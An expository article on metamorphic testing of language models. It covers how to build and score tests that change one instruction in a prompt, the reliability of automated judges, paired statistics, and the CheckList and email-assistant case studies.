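# Metamorphic testing of whether language models follow changed instructions

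## Metamorphic testing and control by instruction

Metamorphic testing checks software by comparing a program's outputs on related inputs. The tester does not need to know the correct output for any single input, only how the outputs should relate to one another. Software engineers introduced the method in the late 1990s for conventional programs. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, which produce text in reply to a written request (the prompt) and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

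Metamorphic testing can be used to check whether instructions control a model's output. The tester changes one instruction in the prompt, such as asking for a table instead of a paragraph, and checks that the reply changes in that respect and no other. Such tests are still rare, since most published metamorphic tests of language models keep the instruction fixed and vary something else.

### The oracle problem

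Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and in the simplest case it is a list of expected outputs. *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century* (Chen and Tse, 2021) says the oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when applying one would take too much time. A route planner illustrates the second case. The tester can easily confirm that a proposed route exists, but confirming that it is the shortest might require comparing it with every other route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the map.

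Some requests to a language model have an oracle. If a user asks for 17 times 23, the answer is 391. But if a user supplies the minutes of a council meeting and asks for a summary, many summaries would be acceptable. No list could contain them all, so a reply that matches none of the listed summaries may still be good.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, names four properties of language models that make the problem worse: their outputs are open-ended, one input has several valid responses, the context strongly affects the reply, and the same prompt can produce different replies. People who label the outputs by hand may therefore disagree about which are correct. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, add that developers often state their requirements only in general terms, such as "helpful" or "unbiased",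 which are hard to turn into an exact check. They also point out that differences in software and hardware can make replies vary even when the model is set to always choose the most probable next word.

### The 1998 proposal and its terms

The method goes back to a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), *Metamorphic Testing*. Testers usually studied the tests that a program failed and paid little further attention to the ones it passed. Chen, Cheung and Yiu argued that a passed test still holds useful information, because the tester can derive new tests from it. They chose the word "metamorphic" because the new test cases evolve from the old ones.

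One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and an error makes the program skip an element whenever it moves to the upper half. The program correctly returns 6 as the position of 25, so this test does not reveal the error. The tester then uses that result to construct two more tests, for the neighbours of 25 in the list. The program should find 18 at position 5 and 40 at position 7, but it finds neither, which reveals the error.

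The standard illustration today is a different one, which later papers supplied: the sine function. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, take a program that returns −0.5365 for sin(12), with the angle in radians, and ask whether that is right. A pocket calculator would settle the matter here, but Chen and Tse set the same problem with 99 decimal places, where no simple oracle is at hand. Trigonometry offers a way round it, because for every angle x

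sin(π − x) = sin x.

The tester runs the program a second time, on π − 12, and compares the two results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty. The tester doesn't need to know the true value of either sine to find this out.

The two runs are linked by a metamorphic relation, a rule that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) define it formally in their review *Metamorphic Testing*. Let f be the function that the program should compute, with inputs from a set X and outputs in a set Y. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f over two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and can be written as a set R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ of permitted combinations. For the sine program, n is 2 and the relation is that if x₂ = π − x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁).

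The original test input, here 12, is the source input. The input derived from it, here π − 12, is the follow-up input. For some relations, the tester also needs the source output to construct the follow-up input. In the list example, the neighbours depend on the position that the program returned. When testing a language model, the tester can send the two inputs in separate conversations, and often should, so that the first reply cannot influence the second. The term "follow-up input" therefore does not mean a later message in the same conversation.

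Satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a defective program that returns 0.5 for every angle satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. To catch it, the tester needs a relation that requires the output to change, such as sin(−x) = −sin x, which the program violates because 0.5 is not −0.5. Relations need not be equations. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results.

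For a sine program, the relation follows from the mathematics, but the definition of a language model does not imply that a request for a table will produce a table. Chen and Tse explain that metamorphic relations began as necessary properties of an algorithm, but testers can also use them to express what users expect of a system. Relations about instructions are of this second type, so a violation shows that the model did not do what a user could reasonably expect, and the tester has to be able to defend that expectation.

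### Invariance and directional relations

According to Terragni, the tester asks how the outputs should "change (or stay the same)" after a systematic change to the input. An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same in the respect tested. If a user asks "When does the library reopen?" and then "What is the library's reopening date?", the model should give the same date both times. A directional relation requires the output to change in a stated way. If the user asks for the reopening date and then for the reason for the closure, a model that gives the date twice has failed.

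In language processing, the distinction comes from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced the testing method CheckList. They took the idea for two of its test types from metamorphic testing. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the model's prediction, such as swapping one place name for another in a sentence whose sentiment (positive or negative) the model has to judge. In a directional expectation test, the change should alter the prediction in a certain way. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) uses the names "invariance relations" and "directional relations". Its example of the first is replacing "good" with "great" in a film review, and its example of the second is replacing "good" with "not good".

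In one of CheckList's directional tests, the tester adds "You are lame." to a message addressed to an airline and expects the predicted sentiment not to become more positive. A model whose prediction does not change passes this test. That is sensible for sentiment, since a message may already be as negative as the scale allows. A relation that tests control has to require a change in the output, because otherwise a model that ignored the new instruction would also pass.

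Invariance relations alone cannot reveal such a model. Suppose that a model returns the same one-paragraph summary of a document whatever the user asks for. The tester sends the council minutes with four different instructions:

| Instruction | Reply | Relation to the first reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise the minutes in one paragraph." | one paragraph | (source input) | |
| "Give me a one-paragraph summary of the minutes." | the same paragraph | must stay the same | pass |
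| "Sumarise the minuts in one paragraph." | the same paragraph | must stay the same | pass |
| "Summarise the minutes as a table." | the same paragraph | must become a table | fail |

The result does not depend on the choice of paraphrases. Write the reply as f(i, m), where i is the instruction and m the material that comes with it. If the model ignores the instruction, the reply depends on the material alone, so that f(i, m) = g(m) for some function g. For any two instructions i and i′ it follows that

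f(i, m) = g(m) = f(i′, m).

Every invariance relation that only rewords the instruction therefore holds, and every relation that requires the reply to differ between i and i′ fails. If the model also ignored the material and always returned the same text, it would pass every kind of invariance test. It would probably do better on them than a model that follows instructions well, because such a model's wording tends to vary a little between runs.

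Requiring only that the reply differ is not enough either, since a model that produced unrelated text each time would pass. The tester has to state which property should change and how, and also require content preservation, meaning that everything the changed instruction does not concern stays the same. A metamorphic test whose two inputs share the task and the material but differ in one instruction can be called a changed-instruction test. It combines a directional relation for the property the user wants changed with an invariance relation for the rest. Checking and scoring the two parts is a separate and, in practice, harder problem.

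### Controllability and three kinds of constraint

Controllability is the degree to which a user can change a stated property of the output by changing the instruction. It applies to each property separately, so a model may readily adjust the length of its replies but take the same side of an argument whichever side the user requests.

Three kinds of instruction recur in such tests. A format constraint specifies the form of the output, such as JSON (a structured data format that programs can read), a table, a length or a number of sentences. A viewpoint constraint specifies whose point of view the text takes. An inclusion constraint requires the output to include or omit something.

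The pairs of prompts below all use the same minutes, which record that the council has postponed the library's reopening from May to September because a surveyor found asbestos in the roof.

| Constraint | Source input | Follow-up input | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | "Summarise the minutes in one paragraph." | "Summarise the minutes as a table." | Prose becomes a table |
| Viewpoint: grammatical person | "As the council's press officer, announce the decision. Write 'we'." | "As the council's press officer, announce the decision. Write 'the council'." | First person becomes third person |
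| Viewpoint: role | "Explain the decision as the council's press officer." | "Explain the decision as the surveyor who inspected the roof." | The speaker, with the speaker's knowledge and concerns |
| Viewpoint: stance | "Write a letter to the newspaper in favour of the delay." | "Write a letter to the newspaper against the delay." | Support becomes opposition |
| Inclusion | "Summarise the minutes and give the reason for the delay." | "Summarise the minutes and leave out the reason for the delay." | The asbestos disappears from the text |

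Viewpoint needs three rows because the word covers three things. Grammatical person is the choice of pronouns and verb forms. Role is the character or office the model writes as, and it affects what the speaker can know and which details matter to them. Stance is the text's position for or against something.

These vary independently. The press officer can write "we" or "the council" without changing office or opinion, and a surveyor can be for or against the delay. If a tester switches from "a council member who supports the delay" to "a parent who opposes it", both role and stance change, so a different reply does not show which of the two the model responded to.

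Content preservation also means something different in each row, because the invariance relation can hold fixed only what the changed instruction should not affect. In the format pair, every fact in the paragraph should reappear in the table. In the inclusion pair, the reason should disappear but the new date should remain. In the stance pair, the two letters will rightly contain different arguments, so the tester can only require that neither misstates the decision, the dates or the facts about the asbestos.

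### The difference from an instruction-following benchmark

An ordinary instruction-following benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts, each with a requirement such as "answer in fewer than 100 words". For each prompt, the evaluator checks one output against one instruction. Chen and colleagues discuss a similar check in their 2018 review, using the sine function. Every correct sine program returns values between −1 and 1, so a value outside that range proves a fault, but this property is not a metamorphic relation because it involves only one input. A benchmark item also involves only one input, so it does not test a metamorphic relation either.

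A single check cannot show whether a model followed the instruction or would have written the same answer without it. A model that always writes about 80 words passes the item above, even though its user has no control over length. It would fail a second prompt that asks the same question with the instruction "answer in at least 300 words". A large benchmark may contain both instructions, and its totals would then suggest the problem. But if the two instructions accompany different questions, the tester cannot tell whether a difference in length comes from the instruction or the question. A check on length alone also doesn't establish that the longer answer agrees with the shorter one.

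The comparison can pass even when both outputs break their instructions. If the tester requires only that the reply to "fewer than 100 words" be shorter than the reply to "fewer than 300 words", replies of 400 and 900 words pass. Where a direct check exists, it is therefore better to apply it to each output as well. The method allows this because, as Chen and colleagues stress in their 2018 review, metamorphic testing works with or without an oracle.

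Format constraints are a good case for such a combination. A short program can check whether a reply is valid JSON, so that property has an oracle. No oracle exists for the quality of the summary inside, so the tester has to compare the two replies. This comparison reveals contradictions between them and information lost from one to the other, but it misses errors they share. If the paragraph and the table both give October as the month of reopening, the pair passes even though the minutes give September.

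## Building and scoring a changed-instruction test

A changed-instruction test runs like any other metamorphic test, but its relation has several parts that need separate checks.

### The relation

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write an input as a pair (i, p), where i is the text to work on and p is the prompt with the instructions. (In the formula f(i, m) above, i is the instruction instead.) In their tests, they change only i and hold p fixed so that the outputs remain comparable, and they treat changes to the prompt as a separate topic. A changed-instruction test instead keeps i and changes p to p′.

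Let c be the constraint that the tester changes and c′ the new one. The source output is y = f(i, p) and the follow-up output is y′ = f(i, p′). The relation requires three things:

- compliance: y′ meets the new constraint c′;
- release: the old constraint c no longer governs y′;
- content preservation: y and y′ agree on everything that the change does not concern.

Suppose the tester changes "Summarise the minutes in one paragraph" to "Summarise the minutes as a table". If the model produces a table and then repeats the old paragraph underneath, the reply contains what the user asked for, but the model is still following the old instruction as well. If the table gives October as the reopening month and the old paragraph gave September, content preservation fails.

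A check for release can wrongly fail a reply that meets the old constraint by coincidence. When the limit rises from 100 words to 300, an 80-word answer satisfies both limits and is not a fault. The tester can avoid this by choosing two constraints that no reply can satisfy together, such as "fewer than 100 words" and "at least 300 words". If the tester only adds a clause, there is no old constraint, so the relation does not include release. The tester also needs to check the source output directly, because a model that always returns a table would otherwise pass when the changed instruction asks for one.

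The closest published design is in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026). Farajidizaji and Raina present it as a study of instruction following, not metamorphic testing, but the two inputs in each pair differ only in the instruction line. They ask for the correct option in a multiple-choice question and then an incorrect one, the sentiment of a text and then its opposite, and the answer to a sum and then twice that answer. They tested five Qwen3.5 models, ranging in size from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

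Their main measure is how often a model still gives the ordinary answer under the unusual instruction, counting only questions it answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, this failure rate was 96% for the smallest model and 4% for the largest. Without the restriction, a weak model can appear to follow the unusual instruction when it is just failing to find the ordinary answer. The smallest model solved under 9% of the problems in one arithmetic set, so it would seldom return the ordinary answer under any instruction.

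The measure shows whether a model has stopped following the original instruction, but not always whether it follows the new one. In the arithmetic task, a model that replied with random wrong numbers would have a failure rate near zero, even though the user asked for exactly double. A full test also has to check that the number is correct.

A model can also follow an added instruction but lose content. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) appended a small constraint, such as a ban on commas, to each of 40 questions and gave the questions to seven models. For most constraints, over 90% of replies complied. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o then listed the factual claims in three models' unconstrained replies and found only 49.8% of them in the constrained replies. A ban on commas is no reason to leave out facts, and the models could keep more.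 When they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without the banned item, they retained 59% to 96% of the original length.

Some of that loss may be ordinary variation, since two replies to the same prompt rarely make all the same points. A tester can measure this variation by computing the overlap between two runs of the unchanged prompt. The tester should also check the follow-up output's claims against the source output, because checking only the source's claims misses any that the follow-up added.

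The tester runs the two inputs in separate sessions, with the same model version and settings, because an earlier reply can influence a later one. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured this effect in Qwen3.5-27B, using multiple-choice questions that the model had at first answered wrongly. A one-sentence note with the correct answer led the model to correct 80% of its errors, but only 23% when the prompt also contained its earlier wrong answer and reasoning. Changes that a user makes in a later message therefore need a separate test.

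### Where the change can stand in the prompt

*Order Matters* (2025) writes a prompt with several constraints as

I = S ⊕ C₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Cₙ,

where S describes the task, each C is a constraint and ⊕ means that one text follows another. A tester can replace one of the constraints or add another at the end. The instruction can also stand in the system message, a text that a developer sets for the whole conversation and that the user usually does not see.

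| Place of the change | Source input | Follow-up input | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced clause | "Summarise the minutes in one paragraph." | "Summarise the minutes as a table." | Few, since the prompt keeps its length and its number of demands |
| Added clause | "Summarise the minutes." | "Summarise the minutes. Mention the cost." | The prompt is longer and makes one more demand |
| System message | "Always answer in one paragraph", then the user's request | "Always answer with a table", then the same request | The user's request may contradict the system message |
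| After the material | The minutes, then "Summarise them in one paragraph." | The minutes, then "Summarise them as a table." | The result may not hold for an instruction before the material |

When one prompt has an added clause, the replies could differ because of the extra text alone. Testers can check for this with a control prompt that adds a clause of similar length unrelated to the property. Ni used a paragraph of everyday sentences as this kind of control, about as long as the persuasive text under study.

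A changed system message can conflict with the user's request. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that process both images and text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 35.7 on format constraints in the system message when the user's message agreed with them and 1.2 when it did not. If a tester changes the system message to ask for a table but leaves "in one paragraph" in the user's request, the test measures which instruction the model prioritizes.

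Ni moved one paragraph of false advice around the prompt to separate the effect of the system message from the effect of position. Moving it from the end of the system message to the top of the user's message, which is almost the same place in the text, changed the error rate by only a few points. Moving it past the question had a much larger effect, and the direction depended on the kind of advice. A bare statement such as "The answer is B" produced 10.9% errors in the system message and 21.7% after the answer options. Advice with a persuasive false argument produced 67.2% errors before the question and 40.4% after the options. Ni studied only advice, on a single model, and position may affect instructions differently, but a tester cannot assume that one position has the strongest effect for every kind of text.

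Studies suggest that the effect of an instruction's position depends on the length of the material. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), moving the instruction from before a competition mathematics problem to after it changed scores by less than 2 percentage points. In *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), which used long reference texts, the model kept to the task more reliably when the instruction came after the text. Both results fit the idea that a model is less likely to follow an instruction when a lot of text comes after it.

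Evidence is mixed on whether a constraint's position in a list affects whether a model meets it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled lists of 2 to 12 constraints and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether a model met a constraint. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models up to 20 constraints and found advantages for constraints near the beginning or the end of the list.

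The safest course is to keep the changed instruction in the same place in both inputs and to report that place. A tester who wants a more general result can repeat the whole test with the instruction elsewhere.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are fictitious. A council wants summaries of 100 building proposals, all of which state a price. The source input is "Summarise the proposal in one paragraph", and the follow-up input adds "Mention the cost". A program searches each summary for the word "cost" and finds it in 62 source outputs and 93 follow-up outputs.

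| | Follow-up output mentions cost | Follow-up output does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source output mentions cost | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Source output does not | 33 | 5 | 38 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

An ordinary benchmark would report 93% compliance. That overstates the user's control, because the model mentioned the cost in 62 summaries without being asked. The instruction raised the rate by 31 percentage points, since 33 pairs gained the word and 2 lost it.

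The net effect of 31 points understates how well the instruction works where it is needed, because only 38 summaries lacked the word to begin with. Of those, 33 gained it, a conversion rate of 87%. A council can use the net effect to estimate how much the extra sentence will change its summaries, and the conversion rate to estimate how likely the sentence is to repair a summary that lacks the cost.

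The conversion rate can overstate the effect of the changed instruction, because some of the 38 summaries may have lacked the word by chance and would have included it in a second run of the same prompt. Suppose the tester reruns the unchanged prompt, and 10 of the 38 summaries gain the word while 10 of the 62 lose it. The total is still 62, but 26% of the summaries that lacked the word now have it. The tester should therefore report the 87% alongside the 26%. The net effect doesn't need this correction, because chance gains and losses tend to cancel out.

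The example so far covers only compliance. To check content preservation, the tester compares the other details in each pair of outputs, such as the building's location and size. A pair passes only if the follow-up output includes the cost and these details agree. Reporting the two results separately is still useful, because a model that ignores the instruction needs a different remedy from one that drops the building's location to make room for the cost.

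### Variation between runs

A single run per input says little about a single pair. If a model follows an instruction in 90% of runs, the probability that it does so five times in a row is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

So a tester who requires five passes out of five would reject this model 41% of the time. With only one run, a model that follows the instruction just half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing.

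The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that the 90% rate applies to every document. If the model instead always succeeded on nine documents out of ten and always failed on the tenth, the average would be the same, but 90% of the documents would pass five times in a row. Repeated runs on each document can distinguish these cases. Users can usually get past a random failure by asking again, but not a failure that happens every time on a particular document.

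Variation also affects tests of content preservation. If each summary has a 90% chance of including the building's size, whatever the instruction, then exactly one summary in a pair will include it 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Those pairs would appear to violate the relation even though the changed instruction had no effect on that detail. Pairs of summaries from the unchanged prompt would differ just as often, so only a rate above 18% is evidence that the model failed.

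Testers can reduce variation by making the model choose the most probable next word at every step. Ni and Farajidizaji and Raina both did this. This method makes results easier to reproduce, though not perfectly reproducible, but it examines only one of the replies a user might receive. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues allowed random choice and drew three replies for each prompt.

### Paired significance tests

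The tester also has to ask whether chance could explain the 31 points. Both outputs of a pair summarise the same proposal, so it would be wasteful to compare 62 out of 100 with 93 out of 100 as if they came from unrelated documents. For yes-or-no results, the usual paired method is McNemar's test. It sets aside the 65 pairs in which both summaries mention the cost or neither does, since they favour neither direction, and uses the 35 that changed. If the instruction had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, like heads and tails. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 33 to 2, in either direction, is

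2 × (1 + 35 + 595) / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.00000004,

or about 1 in 27 million. The terms in the brackets are the numbers of ways in which 35 changed pairs can contain no loss, one loss or two losses.

Any test would detect an effect this large. Pairing matters more when the effect is small. Suppose mentions rose only from 62 to 70, with 9 gains and 1 loss. McNemar's test gives a probability of about 2% for a split that uneven. A test that ignores the pairing gives about 23% for a difference of 8 points, so the tester would probably dismiss a real effect.

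Other scores, such as the share of claims that survive, need a different method. Ni takes the difference between two conditions for each question, averages the differences, and then applies the bootstrap. A program draws questions at random from the original set, with repetition allowed, and recomputes the average many times. The middle 95% of these averages shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions. For the fictitious summaries, this range would run from about 21 to 41 points. If each proposal has five runs, the program should draw whole proposals, because runs on the same document are not independent.

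A tester who tries many instructions also needs to allow for chance results. If 20 instructions have no effect, on average one will still appear to work at the usual 5% significance threshold.

### Checkers

A checker can be a program, a classifier, a language model or a person. Programs suit constraints on form and wording. Purpura and colleagues wrote one for each constraint on formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure in their benchmark. A program returns the same result every time, but it checks only what its author anticipated. The search for "cost" would miss "the council will pay £2 million" and accept "at the cost of some parking spaces".

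A classifier is a model trained to sort texts into categories, such as for and against a proposal. Related models score how similar two texts are in meaning. Cho and colleagues used such scores to compare outputs, with a threshold of 0.8 for "equivalent" and 0.4 for "different". They chose these thresholds after inspecting trial results by hand, at levels that kept 75% of the genuine faults. Similarity is a crude measure of whether content is preserved. A table may score low against a paragraph with the same facts because their formats differ, and two paragraphs that disagree only about the month of reopening may score high.

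Many constraints concern meaning, and testers often check these with a language-model judge, a model that receives the reply and the constraint and decides whether the reply meets it. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how reliable these verdicts are. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 cases, each requiring a verdict on a single criterion, and splits them into easier and harder ones. It scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, so guessing yields 50%. GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, reached 84% on the easier cases and 56% on the harder ones. GPT-5.1 reached 72% on the harder cases.

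OpenAI's o3 scored highest there, at 85%, but that figure is probably too high because o3 was also one of the two models whose agreed verdicts served as the correct labels. However, Pan and colleagues left out all criteria on which four judges agreed at the first attempt, so judges are likely to do better on the routine cases that make up most of a test.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels for 653 constraints: 555 met, 65 not met and 33 partly met. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with 85.8% of the labels, only slightly more than the 85.0% that a judge would match by always answering "met". The judges were good at recognising met constraints, weaker on unmet ones and weakest on partly met ones, which they usually marked as met. They also changed their verdicts when run five times on the same reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 without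 extended reasoning did so at least once on 3% of the constraints, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on 15% and the small Llama 3.2 3B on 35%.

*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) shows the same leniency in practice. On 486 items, people judged 61 constraints unmet, while a language-model judge found only 26 unmet. The model passed 48 of the 61 constraints that people had judged unmet.

How the tester uses a judge greatly affects its accuracy. Pan and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 63% when GPT-4.1 had to check a whole list of criteria at once and answer directly. Accuracy rose to 82% when it checked one criterion per request and reasoned in writing before its verdict, but this required many more requests. They also found judges weak on format and recommend checking it with rules instead. Judges also did poorly at deciding whether a reply keeps to a role, which no simple program can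 check.

A judge scoring content preservation should compare both outputs side by side. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had the same judge rate replies to constrained and unconstrained prompts. Quality appeared to fall by 3.5% when the judge rated each reply alone, and by 23% when it compared the two side by side in random order. Ten human evaluators, who also compared pairs, reported losses about as large or larger, which suggests that the judge missed most of the damage when it rated replies alone.

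When scoring compliance, however, the judge should not be told which output is the follow-up. A checker with the same error rates on both outputs only shrinks the net effect. For example, if it finds 95% of real mentions of the cost and wrongly reports a mention in 10% of summaries without one, the 31-point effect in the worked example would appear as (0.95 − 0.10) × 31, or about 26 points. But a judge told that the user asked for the cost may be more likely to report a mention in the follow-up output, which could inflate the effect.

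People remain the standard for checking the other checkers, though they are slow and don't always agree. In the study by Lee and colleagues, three annotators independently labelled a tenth of the material and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A tester can estimate an automatic checker's error rates by having people label a sample of pairs, including some that the checker passed.

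### Why false alarms can dominate

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when real faults are rare enough. Take 1,000 pairs, of which 5% violate the relation. The checker detects 90% of real violations and wrongly reports 5% of the sound pairs. It then reports 45 of the 50 violations and about 47 of the 950 sound pairs, so only about 49% of its reports are real. In general, if v is the share of true violations, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of reports that are real is

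v·d / (v·d + (1 − v)·a).

If 30% of the pairs violated the relation, the same checker would be right in 89% of its reports. The better a model follows instructions, the less likely each reported violation is to be real. The checker also overstates the overall failure rate, reporting about 9% of the pairs when the true figure is 5%. Running several checks on each pair produces more false alarms. If the checks for compliance, release and content preservation each had an independent false-alarm rate of 5%, 14% of sound pairs would fail at least one of them.

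Cho and colleagues examined 937 reported violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, the lenient judge reported 26 violations, and people considered the constraint met in half of them, even though the judge wrongly reported only about 3% of the constraints that people considered met.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. In the example, cutting false alarms from 5% of sound pairs to 1% would raise the share of reports that are real from 49% to 83%, whereas perfect detection would raise it only to 51%. A second checker can reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's, but two language models may well misread the same sentence in the same way. A person could reread the 92 or so reported pairs. That would remove the false alarms but not find the 5 violations the checker missed,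 so the person should also read a sample of the passed pairs.

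## From CheckList to an email assistant: tests that expect a change

Before most language software could take instructions, researchers were already testing whether its output changed as expected. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList to test models with one fixed task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Ribeiro later applied the same ideas to a language model that edits email as the user instructs. Since then, a few companies have described how they test changes to their own products' prompts.

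### CheckList

Testers using CheckList work from a grid whose rows are linguistic capabilities, such as handling names or negation, and whose columns are three types of test. Besides invariance and directional expectation tests, CheckList has minimum functionality tests, which use simple examples with known answers. For instance, a model should not rate "The food is not poor" as negative. These tests check one output at a time, so they are not metamorphic.

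The directional test that adds an insult to a message works like this:

1. The tester takes a real tweet addressed to an airline and records the model's sentiment score.
2. The tester adds a negative sentence, such as "You are lame.", and records the new score.
3. The model fails if the new score is more positive than the old one by over 0.1.

The margin keeps small changes from counting as failures. If a score rose from 0.30 to 0.35 after the insult, the model would pass, but if it rose to 0.45, the model would fail. Ribeiro and colleagues ran this and other tests on sentiment models that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. The percentages below are failure rates.

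| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a negative sentence | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Add a positive sentence | Directional | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Replace one place name with another | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Rate sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

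Google's model rated about a third of the tweets as clearly more positive after the insult was added. Microsoft's model failed on only 0.8%, but an unchanged score also counted as a pass, so this result doesn't show that the model usually lowered its score.

Another of CheckList's directional tests does catch a model that ignores the change. The model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing, such as "What does India think of Donald Trump?" and "What India thinks about Donald Trump?". The tester replaces the name in only one of them, so the correct answer becomes "no". Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, failed this test in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases.

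Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the method with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment model. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, about half of them minimum functionality tests and the rest split roughly equally between the other two types. The team implemented about 20 of the tests and found many bugs that its own extensive testing had missed.

In a separate experiment, 18 participants each had two hours to test a model. Those who received CheckList's list of capabilities found an average of 5.5 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those without it. But the participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the experiment does not show how much comparing two outputs helps.

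All these tests changed the text the model analysed. The sentiment models did not take instructions, so the tests could not check whether the models followed them.

### The email assistant

In a 2023 blog post with Scott Lundberg, *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, Ribeiro moved on to an application that takes instructions. They invented an email assistant and ran it on ChatGPT. The user highlights part of an email and types a request, such as to decline politely or make a draft more concise.

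A fixed prompt explained this task to the model and had slots for the user's instruction, the highlighted text and a label marking the text as from a received email or a draft. The model had to return only the result of applying the instruction. It had to guess if the instruction was unclear, and it could not refuse or reply with a question. Ribeiro and Lundberg did not try to find the best prompt because they only wanted to illustrate the testing process.

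They used ChatGPT to suggest what people might ask of such a tool, then edited its list and asked for more ideas. For test material, they collected 60 emails. ChatGPT wrote 30 of them, and the other 30 came from a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. They then tested three uses of the assistant:

| Instruction | Property checked | Checker | Outputs checked | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
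| Decline politely | The reply is a polite refusal | ChatGPT | One | 53.3% |
| Shorten the draft | The result is shorter than the draft | Program | One | Close to zero |
| Shorten the draft | The result keeps the important information | ChatGPT | One | 8.3% |
| Extract action items | The list includes watering the plants | Question about the output | One | 4 of 10 |
| Extract action items, in two wordings | Both lists have the same meaning | ChatGPT | Two | 16.7% |

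The shortening test compares the user's draft with the model's shortened version, so it examines only one output of the model. The action-item test used ten additional emails. Each contained a reminder to water the plants, so the testers knew at least one item that the assistant should find. ChatGPT had worded the reminder in different ways. For four of the emails, the assistant replied that there were no action items.

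Only the last test in the table is metamorphic, and Ribeiro and Lundberg call it that. It is an invariance test in which they reworded the instruction and expected the same list of action items. The assistant failed on 10 of the 60 emails. Some of the differences between the lists may be defensible, because the original instruction asked for items the user "may need" to put on a list and the new one asked for items the user "may want" to put there. A reader could reasonably include more items under the second wording.

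The post also proposes a test of control, in which the tester changes "make it more concise" to "make it much more concise" and expects the output to reflect the difference. This is a directional relation on the instruction itself, but Ribeiro and Lundberg report no result for it. The tester would have to compare the two lengths and check that the shorter version still contains the important information. Some emails would be unsuitable because the first shortening leaves nothing to cut.

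#### Failures and repair

Most of the failures to decline occurred because ChatGPT had not written a reply at all, which had little to do with politeness. A test of one ability can therefore reveal a fault in another. To learn more about the information lost when emails were shortened, Ribeiro and Lundberg showed ChatGPT the failed emails and asked it to find what they had in common and write more emails like them. The failure rate on the new emails was 23.5%. This rate is a poor guide to performance on ordinary email because the new examples were meant to be difficult, but they gave the testers more failures to search for a pattern.

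Ribeiro and Lundberg say that better prompting could correct the missing replies, but they do not report a revised prompt or a second round of tests. The prompt already included the instruction to always respond in three places, so another reminder might not have helped. They could have tested the reminders by running the same emails with and without them and counting the missing replies. Terragni notes that developers may be able to deal with a metamorphic violation by refining the prompt or filtering the outputs, although the root cause may be in the model.

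#### What one case can show

The email assistant shows that two people can build useful tests for an open-ended application without a labelled dataset. It also shows why testers need to look at the failures as well as the failure rates. The rates apply to one unrefined prompt and a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 69% for 4 failures in 10, and about 9% to 28% for 10 in 60.

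The checker adds further uncertainty. Ribeiro and Lundberg argue that ChatGPT can judge its own outputs because checking a text is easier than writing one, as the judge does not have to plan the text and can consider one property at a time. They support this with a few examples but report no measured error rates. They also say that a judge for such tests should above all avoid false alarms, since a tester who cannot trust a reported failure learns nothing from it. If the judge wrongly reported even 5% of the sound pairs as failures, that alone would account for two or three of the 10 failures in the paraphrase test.

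The case provides almost no evidence about control. The assistant received several different instructions, but nobody compared its outputs to see whether changing the instruction had the intended effect.

### Changes to the prompts of real products

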